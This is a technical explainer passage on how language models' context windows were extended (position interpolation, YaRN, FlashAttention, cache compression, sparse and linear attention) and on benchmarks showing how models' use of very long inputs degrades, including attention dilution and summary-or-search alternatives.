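Softmax gives almost all the weight to a token with a score like that, wherever the useful information is. This would explain why the model could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was at position 2,900. Chen and colleagues considered this failure especially striking because the model had constantly encountered distances of 100 tokens in training.

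Ordinary further training on longer texts extended the effective window slowly, from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 training steps.

### Position interpolation and YaRN

Chen and colleagues instead compressed the positions to fit the range the model already knew. If $L$ is the old window and $L'$ the new one, the model replaces each position $m$ with:

$$m' = m\,\frac{L}{L'}$$

The model divides every position by four to stretch its window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. Position 8,000 becomes 2,000, and 8,001 becomes 2,000.25. The model has never trained on fractional positions, but sine and cosine change smoothly, so attention scores at positions between familiar ones can have only small errors.

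This change alone brought perplexity at 8,192 tokens below 20. Chen and colleagues then trained the models for 1,000 more steps with the ordinary next-token objective. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on books.

| Version | Perplexity with 2,048 tokens | With 8,192 | With 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Further training without interpolation, to 8,192 | 7.21 | 7.69 | not reported |
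| Interpolation to 8,192 | 7.13 | 6.95 | not reported |
| Interpolation to 32,768 | 7.23 | 6.91 | 6.77 |

The version without interpolation had ten times as many training steps, but its predictions still got worse as the context grew. With interpolation, a sixteenfold increase in context lowered perplexity by about 6 percent, so distant text again helped only a little on average. Interpolation also made some predictions on short texts slightly worse, because it packed the old positions more tightly.

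In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) argued that plain interpolation makes it harder for a model to track the order of nearby tokens. In the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, neighbouring tokens are normally 57 degrees apart. A 32-fold stretch reduces this to less than 2 degrees, which makes "dog bites" harder to distinguish from "bites dog".

YaRN therefore treats each pair according to its wavelength, the number of tokens it takes to complete a turn. In the Llama 2 models, which had a window of 4,096 tokens, pairs with wavelengths under 128 tokens keep their original speed. These pairs have turned at least 32 times within the old window, so a longer text produces no unfamiliar angles in them. Pairs with wavelengths above 4,096 tokens never completed a turn in that window, and YaRN slows them by the full stretch factor. Pairs in between get a mixture of the two treatments.

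YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant that rises with the stretch factor and is about 1.8 for a 32-fold extension. In the earlier example with "Marguerite", "lamp" and "signed", this would raise the weight on "Marguerite" from 0.79 to 0.95. Peng and colleagues chose the constant by measuring which values gave the lowest perplexity. The multiplication may help because it sharpens the attention weights, which partly offsets attention dilution.

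YaRN extended Llama 2 to 128,000 tokens with 600 steps of training on 64,000-token passages from books. A simpler method raises the base in the rotary formula from its usual 10,000, which slows the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions much more than the fast ones. Meta's Code Llama raised the base to 1 million.

These methods let developers adapt an existing model with little computation, but newer models also spend much of their pretraining on long texts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that trained on sequences of 64,000 tokens from the start. DeepSeek raised the length to a million after 34 trillion of the 45 trillion training tokens, so about a quarter of the pretraining used the longer sequences.

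### What FlashAttention saves

Until 2022, attention scores took up too much memory for very long texts. A million tokens form $10^{12}$ pairs, so at two bytes per score, one head's table of scores would fill 2 terabytes (TB). The largest Llama 1 model had 64 heads in each layer. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) puts the total memory that model would have needed for a million tokens at 130.5 TB, nearly all of it for one layer's scores.

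*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program never needs to store the whole table of scores. A graphics processor has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. Standard programs wrote all the scores to the main memory, read them back to apply softmax, then wrote out the weights and read those back. FlashAttention loads one block of keys and values at a time into the fast memory, computes the scores, adds the block's contribution to a running total and discards the scores.

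The program can process softmax one block of scores at a time because it can wait until the end to divide by the sum of all the exponentials. In the three-token example, the first block might contain "Marguerite" and "lamp". Their exponentials add up to 8.39, and the sum of their values, each multiplied by its exponential, is (73.9, 10). The second block contains "signed", with an exponential of 1 and a value of (0, 0). The totals become 9.39 and (73.9, 10), and dividing the second by the first gives (7.9, 1.1), the same result as before. The real program also rescales the totals as it goes, to prevent the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer.

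FlashAttention gives the exact result, apart from rounding. Dao and colleagues compared it with standard attention on a medium-sized GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did more arithmetic than standard attention because it recomputed the scores when training needed them again. It was still nearly six times as fast because it moved less data, and moving data had taken up most of the processor's time.

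With FlashAttention, the extra memory that attention needs grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The arithmetic is still quadratic. The data traffic is too, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out in its survey of attention methods, although there is far less of it than before. FlashAttention made windows of tens of thousands of tokens much more practical, but a window of a million still requires nearly four million times as many comparisons per head as the first GPT's window of 512.

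### The key-value cache

When a model generates text, each new token's query needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Recomputing them at every step would be extremely slow, so the program stores them in a key-value cache. For a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value and 2 bytes per number, the cache for one token takes up:

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

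The first 2 is for the key and the value, and the last is the number of bytes. A million tokens require about 131 gigabytes (GB). An H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, has 80 GB, so the cache for one long conversation would not fit in its memory, even without the model's parameters. The processor also has to read the cache to produce each new token.

Developers can reduce every number in the calculation. The 8 key-value heads already reflect one saving, grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one set of keys and values. If each of the 32 query heads had its own keys and values, the cache for a million tokens would take up 524 GB. Sharing them in groups of four cuts the cache to a quarter of that size.

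*GQA* (2023) describes how to convert an existing model to grouped-query attention by averaging the key and value matrices of the heads in each group, then continuing pretraining for a small fraction of the original steps. The heads in a group keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values. If one head had specialised in names and another in verbs, both would have to locate them using the same keys.

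DeepSeek's latent attention compresses the cache. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each layer stores one short vector per token, from which learned matrices can produce the keys and values for all heads. Each layer also stores a small separate key with the token's rotary position. The compression discards any detail of the keys and values that does not fit into the short vector, but DeepSeek reported performance comparable to standard attention.

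Both methods still store something for every token in every layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family that merges neighbouring tokens. Some layers use learned weights to combine the data for a few tokens into one entry, while others combine many more tokens per entry. Merging "dog", "bites" and "man" into one vector saves two entries, but later tokens then can't put attention weight on "man" without also putting it on the other two. Every layer also keeps a sliding window of recent tokens unmerged to preserve nearby detail.

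At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4's cache is about 2 percent of the size of a standard cache with 8 key-value heads, the arrangement used in the calculation above. The three.dev article traces the savings across several models. The figures here use decimal units, and those for the early models are hypothetical because those models could not accept a million tokens.

| Model | Main change | Cache for a million tokens |
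|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | None: each head has its own keys and values | 2,621 GB |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | Grouped-query attention | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Latent attention | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | One byte for most numbers | 48 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | Fewer entries than tokens | 3.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | Caches shared between layers, half a byte per number | 0.89 GB |

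### Selecting a few hundred entries

Even with a smaller cache, attention takes a lot of computation because each query still has to be compared with every entry. Sparse attention restricts each query to some of the entries. Older versions, such as the one in GPT-3, chose them using fixed patterns based on position. In DeepSeek's version, a small additional network called the indexer gives every entry a rough score based on its content, and the full attention calculation uses only the highest-scoring entries.

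In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each query uses 512 selected entries, however long the text is, plus the latest 128 tokens. Everything else has a weight of exactly zero in that layer. Full attention might give "Marguerite" a tiny weight, which training could then increase. With sparse selection, the name has no direct influence unless the indexer ranks it among the top 512.

Selection reduces computation but not storage, because the model has to keep all the entries in case the next query selects different ones. The indexer still scans the whole text, so its work for a complete document remains quadratic, although each comparison takes much less computation than in full attention.

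Subquadratic, a company that specialises in long contexts, says it has removed this last quadratic step. Its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) states that the computation for both selection and attention grows in proportion to the length of the text. The company calculates that at 4 million tokens, one of its attention layers needs 575 times fewer operations than full grouped-query attention. If the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis holds, a method this fast cannot find the best matches on every possible input, but ordinary text may be much easier than the worst case.

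### Memory of a fixed size

Linear attention goes further and stops the cache from growing at all. In standard attention, softmax takes the exponential of each query-key product, so the model has to keep every key. Without the exponential, it can regroup the calculation:

$$\sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q$$

The sum in brackets does not involve the query, so the model can add each token's contribution once and then discard the token's key and value. If each key and value has 128 numbers, the sum is a 128-by-128 table. For the 32 layers and 8 heads in the earlier calculation, these tables take up about 8 megabytes in total, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million.

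This brings back the main weakness of recurrent networks, a fixed-size state that has to hold the whole past. A query retrieves a value without interference only if the stored keys are at right angles to one another, and a 128-dimensional space holds only 128 such keys. With 16,000 tokens in the table, the query for "Marguerite" would also retrieve parts of many other values. Gated versions can keep some information and discard the rest, as an LSTM does, but they cannot keep every token separately.

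Hybrid models combine layers of this kind with a smaller number of full attention layers, which can retrieve individual tokens. If 8 of the 32 layers in the example used full attention, the cache for a million tokens would fall from 131 GB to about 33 GB. The cache for those 8 layers would still grow with the text, and fewer layers would have direct access to each old token. Sliding-window layers make a similar compromise by storing only recent tokens exactly and depending on other layers for information from further back.

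### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines most of these savings, but not linear attention. All 40 of its layers use a 128-token sliding window, and the first two use only that. The other 38 can also use the rest of the text, but only four of them create a cache for it, and the remaining 34 reuse those four caches.

The size of the cache follows from the design. An entry contains 512 numbers of half a byte each, plus 32 bytes of scaling factors, for a total of 288 bytes. The key that the indexer uses takes up another 68 bytes. Three of the four caches have one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth has one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token:

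$$2.5 \times (288 + 68) = 890 \text{ bytes}$$

At this rate, a million tokens take up 0.89 GB, about 1/147 of the 131 GB in the standard calculation. (The sliding windows need some extra memory, but it does not grow with the text.)

Each part of the design gives something up:

- **Shared caches.** A layer that reuses another layer's cache cannot store its own version of the text. Most layers also reuse an earlier layer's choice of 512 entries, so if that choice omits "Marguerite", they omit it too.
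- **Half-byte numbers.** Four bits can represent at most 16 different values, so the model rounds every stored number heavily. DeepSeek included this rounding in the later stages of training so that the model could adapt. It kept a full byte for the sliding windows, which were more sensitive to rounding.
- **A shortlist for later searches.** In the second half of the network, the first layer searches the whole text and also picks 2,048 blocks of eight positions. Later layers that make a new selection can choose only from these 16,384 positions. The shortlist would cover all forty pages of the novel, but it excludes more than 98 percent of a million-token text.
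- **Half the layers for most of the input.** When the model reads a prompt, most tokens pass through only the first 20 layers. This nearly halves the cost of reading but gives those tokens less processing than the ones the model generates.
- **Approximate reconstruction.** The data for the sliding windows expires a few minutes after use. Each layer's window reaches back another 128 tokens, so restoring 20 layers exactly would mean processing 2,560 tokens again. DeepSeek processes only the last 128 and accepts slightly different results.

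As a result, generating a token takes only about a quarter more computation with a million tokens of context than with 4,000.

DeepSeek reports that the rounding and the approximate reconstruction had marginal or negligible effects on quality, and that the model performs better overall than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has a larger cache. But the newer model also has almost twice as many parameters (552 billion against 284 billion) and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Those advantages could hide a loss of quality from the smaller cache, especially on tasks that depend on one detail in a very long text.

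### Windows on offer in late 2026

Million-token windows appeared in previews before they became generally available. When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, the general release had a window of 128,000 tokens. A limited preview offered a million, and Google had tested 10 million in research, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted on his blog. Anthropic raised the limit of Claude Sonnet 4 from 200,000 tokens to a million in August 2025. By then, Google and OpenAI both had million-token models, according to Willison (2025).

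Long prompts often cost more per token. In March 2026, Anthropic made the full million-token window available at its standard price for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Willison observed that Google still charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000.

A million tokens is about 700,000 words, or seven novels. Smaller companies have since announced longer windows. Subquadratic released SubQ Savant on December 2, 2026, with a window of 4 million tokens, and says the model takes 45 seconds to start answering when the window is full. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reported the July launch of Protea, a group of models with windows of up to 10 million tokens. Mirendil (2026) announced that its coding model Fern also holds up to 10 million tokens, although EconoTimes' *Mirendil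 Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) found access still listed as "coming soon" in mid-November.

| Model | Maker | Largest window |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 1 million tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 1 million tokens |
| SubQ Savant | Subquadratic | 4 million tokens |
| Protea | Refiant | 10 million tokens |
| Fern | Mirendil | 10 million tokens |

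In August 2024, the company Magic said it had trained a model with a 100-million-token window, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). Magic calculated that Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 H100s to store a cache of that length for one user.

These figures are the makers' own limits on input, and a model may accept far more text than it can use well. But windows this large do prevent the simplest of the three ways to lose the name on page 1, which is for that page to fall outside the window. At 400 tokens a page, a million tokens hold 2,500 pages, and 10 million hold 25,000.

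The $k$ in the GPT formula has grown from 512 to as much as 10 million, but it is still finite. Mirendil describes Fern's window as enough for days of work by an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that runs for weeks would exceed that window, so its developers would have to summarise the older text or search it separately. Either step can drop a detail before the model can use it.

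## Long inputs that models accept but use poorly, 2023 to 2026

A model can accept a million tokens and still miss the information it needs. Researchers usually check for this with the needle-in-a-haystack test, where they hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model for the fact it contains. Many models came to do this almost perfectly but did worse on harder tests.

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models a question and 10 to 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last, and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, and at its worst was lower than when the model answered from memory without any passages.

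RULER (2024) combined eight versions of the needle test with five harder tasks, such as tracking a variable through a chain of assignments or finding the most frequent words in a text. Many models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens did poorly at that length.

Most needle tests are easy because the question and the needle usually share words, and attention can match identical words without using their meaning. NoLiMa (2025) removed this overlap. In one example, the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 percent on short texts to 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text scores.

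Chroma also tested needles that match a question by meaning, and tasks as simple as copying a series of repeated words. The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* reports that the study covered 18 leading models and that performance got worse as the input grew. It also notes that Chroma benefits from such findings because it sells a database for supplying models with outside information.

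### Scores up to a million tokens

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. The tasks included finding eight related items in a text, combining scattered facts, following links in a graph, answering questions about software and learning a task from examples in the context. The overall scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are averages over a range of lengths.

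| Model | Score, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Score, 8,000 to 1 million tokens | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 26% |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

Scores fell by an average of 24 percent across all 26 models. The true effect of length is probably larger, because one of the three groups of tests behind each score used texts of fixed length and contributed the same amount to both columns. However, some of the decline reflects short windows, because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model. Claude Opus 4.5, which has a window of 200,000 tokens, dropped from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000.

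Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, but its results varied widely by task. Its average for finding the eight related items fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when the range of input lengths extended to a million tokens, while its average for learning from examples was still 98.3. Examples of the same task contain similar information, so missing a few does little harm. The scores of models that wrote out their reasoning before answering generally fell less than those of other models, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

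Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a much larger test of a narrower skill, answering questions about a set of documents. The test covered 35 models with downloadable weights and used 172 billion tokens in total. A program generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so the models could not have seen the answers in training and the program could mark replies automatically. Some questions asked about people or things that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

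Among the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the longer length. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points. Only Llama 3.2 1B did not get worse, but it scored 25 percent at the shorter length and 29 percent at the longer one, a gain Roig attributes to noise. Eleven models were also tested at 200,000 tokens, with very different results.

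| Model | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens | At 128,000 | At 200,000 | Fabrication at 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% | 43% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% | 47% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 72% |

GLM 4.6 seemed reliable at 128,000 tokens, but its performance dropped sharply at 200,000, a length it officially supports. A good score at one length is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next. The longer inputs also contained more documents, which by itself made some questions harder. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder still answered 82 percent of questions about single documents correctly, but its accuracy on questions that combined several documents fell from 93 to 61 percent.

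Mirendil reports a similar gap for Fern at 10 million tokens, where the model found a single fact 100 percent of the time but scored only 45 percent when it had to combine several.

### Attention dilution

Part of the difficulty is simple arithmetic. The softmax step in attention divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens in the context. Suppose that one of $N$ tokens is relevant, that its score is $D$ higher than the others, and that the others all have the same score. Subtracting that shared score from every token leaves the weights unchanged, so each irrelevant token contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator. The relevant token contributes $e^D$, and its weight is:

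$$\text{weight} = \frac{e^D}{e^D + N - 1}$$

With a lead of 5, the relevant token gets $e^D \approx 148$ times the weight of any other single token, but a million other tokens together far outweigh it. To keep half of the total weight, it needs $e^D = N - 1$, so its lead has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length, by about 0.69 for every doubling.

| Tokens in the context | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for half the weight |
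|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 6.9 |
| 16,000 | 0.9% | 9.7 |
| 128,000 | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| 1 million | 0.015% | 13.8 |
| 10 million | 0.0015% | 16.1 |

The formula assumes a single relevant token, equal scores for the rest and a lead that does not change with length. Real scores vary, which tends to reduce the relevant token's share of attention further. If the irrelevant scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of a million would be nearly 5, about as high as the relevant token's. A longer novel also has more names, some of which will resemble the right answer.

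Training can partly offset dilution by making the query and key vectors longer, which raises the right token's lead in score over the others. A lead of 15 would give that token 77 percent of the weight among a million tokens. But training on short texts rewards only the lead that short texts require. An attention head that learns to put half its weight on the right token among 8,000 would, with the same lead, put only 0.8 percent on it among a million.

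A relevant token can also stand out with a small attention weight if the values of the irrelevant tokens point in random directions, because those values mostly cancel out. The average of a million random vectors of length 1 has a length of only about 0.001, so a weight of 0.3 percent could still be enough. Many layers in recent models also do not compare all the tokens, because they use sliding windows or select a limited number of entries.

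Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to read a collection of documents followed by a question, then write the four-digit code of the document that best answered the question. Training used 256 documents at a time, and the largest test used 10,000, or about a million tokens. For comparison, they trained a conventional search model of the same size, which picks the document whose vector is closest to the question's. This model converts each document into a vector separately, so the documents do not compete for attention.

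| Documents | Language model correct | Search model correct | Correct document's share of attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 0.01 |

The last column compares the size of the correct document's contribution to one attention layer's output with the size of the whole output, just before the model answered. The whole output shrank by only about a third, so a mixture of wrong documents' contributions had replaced the correct one's. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still scored the correct document highest for 33 percent of questions, but the model answered only 18.8 percent correctly, so for some questions the rest of the network could not use the correct document even though a head had ranked it first.

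Dilution cannot account for the whole decline. The search model also fell to 20.2 percent, because a larger collection contained more documents that looked like good answers. The correct document's score fell too, although the formula assumes that its lead stays constant. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent. That is close to the search model's result, so the growing number of similar documents may explain much of the drop.

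### Attention sinks and the neglected middle

Softmax also makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even if nothing in the text is relevant to the current token. Trained models commonly put the spare weight on the first token, whose value vector adds little to the result. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. This is probably why most of the attention in Dou and colleagues' reward model went to marker tokens. A heavy weight on the start of a text therefore does not mean that the model is using the content there.

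Attention sinks caused problems for programs that saved memory by keeping only recent tokens. Once the first tokens dropped out of the cache, the heads could no longer place spare attention weight on them harmlessly, and the models' predictions became much worse. StreamingLLM (2023) solved this by keeping the first few tokens permanently. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead have a built-in sink, a learned constant in the softmax denominator that takes up weight without contributing a value.

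A sink of this kind does little against dilution. If its score is 7 above that of ordinary tokens, it takes 52 percent of the attention weight among 1,000 such tokens but only 0.1 percent among a million. Irrelevant text therefore draws weight away from the sink as well as from the relevant word.

Sinks are at most part of the reason models neglect the middle of a text. The causal mask, which stops tokens from drawing on later ones, probably also contributes. Every later token can take in information from page 1 and pass it on, while a page near the end has few tokens after it. Recent text has a different advantage, because many position encodings favour short distances and next-token training rewards attention to nearby words, which are usually the most useful. The middle benefits less from either effect. How much each cause contributes is uncertain, and training data in which instructions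 come at the beginning or end could add to the bias.

If the question comes after the documents, the mask also prevents the model from using the question while it processes them. *Lost in the Middle* tested putting the question both before and after the text. This made models almost perfect at looking up entries in a long list but barely helped with the Wikipedia passages.

### Sharpening attention and pruning the text

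If the required lead grows with the logarithm of the length, an obvious repair is to multiply all the scores by that logarithm. Scalable softmax does this, using a constant $s$ to set the strength. The relevant token's lead becomes $sD \log N$, and its weight is approximately:

$$\text{weight} \approx \frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - sD}}$$

If $sD$ is greater than 1, the weight rises towards 1 as the text grows. Gollapudi and colleagues started training with $s = 0.43$, so the lead $D$ must be at least 2.3 for the weight to rise. With a lead of 3, the weight would be 88 percent among 1,000 tokens and 98 percent among a million, compared with 2 percent and 0.002 percent under ordinary softmax. With a lead of 2, the weight would still fall from 28 to 13 percent over the same range. If a wrong token has the highest score, sharpening gives that token more weight.

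Pruning reduces $N$ instead. Partway through the network, Gollapudi and colleagues used the model's own attention scores to select 256 documents and hid all the others from the later layers. They tested both repairs, and a learned sink, on three sets of questions. The figures below are the percentages of correct first choices with the largest collections, of about 8,600 documents for Natural Questions and 10,000 for the other two. (The paper's text gives slightly different values for a few of them.)

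| Version | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Learned sink | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Scalable softmax | 16.5 | 30.3 | 56.8 |
| Pruning to 256 documents | 18.8 | 34.6 | 78.5 |
| Scalable softmax and pruning | 20.5 | 34.3 | 72.5 |
| Separate search model | 20.2 | 39.6 | 79.5 |

Both repairs closed most of the gap to the search model on all three sets, which is good evidence that dilution had caused much of it. After scaling, the correct document still received only 1.9 percent of the attention in the measured layer, up from 0.18 percent. The repairs also gave the language model little advantage over the search model, which needs about a thousandth of the memory.

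The repaired language model did better than the search model on LIMIT, a collection of short biographies with questions that are easier to answer by matching exact wording than by general similarity. With 10,000 biographies, the repaired model was correct 13.5 percent of the time and the search model 2.9 percent. But the repaired model's accuracy also declined steadily as the collection grew, from 50 percent with 46 biographies.

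Another approach is to replace softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. The simplest, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights add up to 1. In the example with one relevant token, that token gets all the weight if its score is at least 1 higher than the others, however many there are. Entmax is a family of functions that ranges from softmax to sparsemax and beyond.

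This works less well in practice than the arithmetic suggests. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of attention in models with 345 million parameters, all using the same position encoding and trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. DashAttention uses entmax to choose a variable number of text blocks, while NSA and HiLS each choose blocks up to a fixed limit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single-needle test and the change in entropy, a measure of how widely attention spreads, between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens.

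| Attention | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 2.64 |
| DashAttention | 85 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
| NSA | 89 | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0.31 |
| HiLS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 0.20 |

A rise of 2.64 in entropy is like spreading attention evenly over 14 times as many tokens. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length halved the change for full attention, to 1.31, and partly restored its ability to find needles. DashAttention's entropy also changed considerably, even though it uses entmax.

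NSA's attention stayed concentrated, but NSA still failed. Concentrated attention helps only if the model has picked the right part of the text, and as texts grew, NSA ranked the block containing the answer first much less often. HiLS's rankings barely changed, but HiLS was sensitive to position encoding and scored zero at 16,000 tokens with ordinary rotary encoding. Even the best version's accuracy at tracking variables fell from 73 percent at 8,000 tokens to 52 percent at 512,000. These are very small models, and full attention in a large model trained on long texts would not fail so early.

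### Summaries and search instead of long context

Developers can also leave most of the text outside the model's context. In the Nvidia study *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The first method was for agents, whose context fills up with their own actions and the results. When the context reached a threshold, such as 12,000 tokens, the model wrote a brief, and a new conversation began with only the original task and that brief. Belcak and colleagues found that an ordinary summary worked poorly because it gave too much space to things that no longer mattered. The best briefs repeated the task almost word for word, stated what the model was doing and planned to do next, and listed only the facts needed for the remaining work.

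Some developers stored long documents in files and gave the model simple search commands. The model looked for a name, number or phrase, read a short passage around each match, and searched again with other words if necessary. If its context still filled up, it wrote a short summary and continued.

The table compares the models' scores with full context and with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The first three tests are agent tasks: fixing software, working in a command line, and answering questions that require two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. The last three involve long documents.

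| Test | Opus 4.5, full context | Opus 4.5, limited | GPT-5.6 Sol, full context | GPT-5.6 Sol, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES | 81.0 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 87.1 |
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Limiting the context made little difference to most scores and improved some considerably. In a stricter version, the models started a new conversation after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4, close to their scores with full context.

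Few of the agent tasks had long histories, which makes the results less surprising. With no limit, half of the SWE-bench Verified runs with Opus 4.5 used fewer than 32,000 tokens, and half of those with GPT-5.6 Sol used fewer than 18,000. Belcak and colleagues call a context long when it approaches a significant fraction of a typical frontier model's window, which they put at about 256,000 tokens or more. Their experiment provides little evidence about agents that accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens of relevant history.

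The gains on documents may come partly from extra work as well as from shorter context. On LOONG, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer than 100 tokens per question when it had the full text, and nearly 4,000 when it searched with the 48,000-token limit. On LongBench v2, where it wrote similar amounts under both conditions, its score rose by only 1.8 points. Some full-context scores were also easy to beat, because the RULER texts in the study had 256,000 or 500,000 tokens, too many for Opus 4.5's window. The texts did fit in GPT-5.6 Sol's window, but searching still raised its score from 65.5 to 96.4.

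Weaker models handled the 16,000-token limit less well, and all five open models that Belcak and colleagues tested lost accuracy on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0 to 3.6 percent, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between briefs.

Short contexts make tokens cheaper to generate, but they do not always lower the customer's bill. Belcak and colleagues measured the cost of generating tokens with three open models on rented processors. It was 3.6 to 7 times as high with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Assuming that prices for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would fall in a similar way, they estimated that agent tasks would cost between about a ninth and a half as much. At the prices customers paid, GPT-5.6 Sol cost more with briefs than without them in 21 of 22 settings because, although its contexts were shorter, it wrote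 more and had to process more text that it had not already processed. Opus 4.5 cost less with briefs in 15 of the 22.

Searching documents brought clearer savings. At list prices, answering the LOONG questions with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1,090 using the full texts and $250 to $423 using search. But on LongBench v2, search raised the model's cost from $79 to $90.

### The case for long windows

Summaries and searches can both lose information. A summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what later steps will need. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin many times and then has to report the result of one particular toss. No summary of limited length can record every toss. Their solution is to save the whole history in a file that the agent can search, but the agent must then identify when a search is needed.

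Searching works best when the model knows which words to look for. In the lighthouse novel, a search for "keeper" would lead to page 1, which gives the name Marguerite. A question about how her attitude to the sea changes has no obvious keyword, and the evidence could be anywhere in the book. Models can try synonyms or read the text in sections, but if most of it is relevant, they must still read nearly all of it. FRAMES, which requires facts from several articles, was the one agent test on which both models did worse at every limit, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks may benefit from long context, though they found none that clearly required it.

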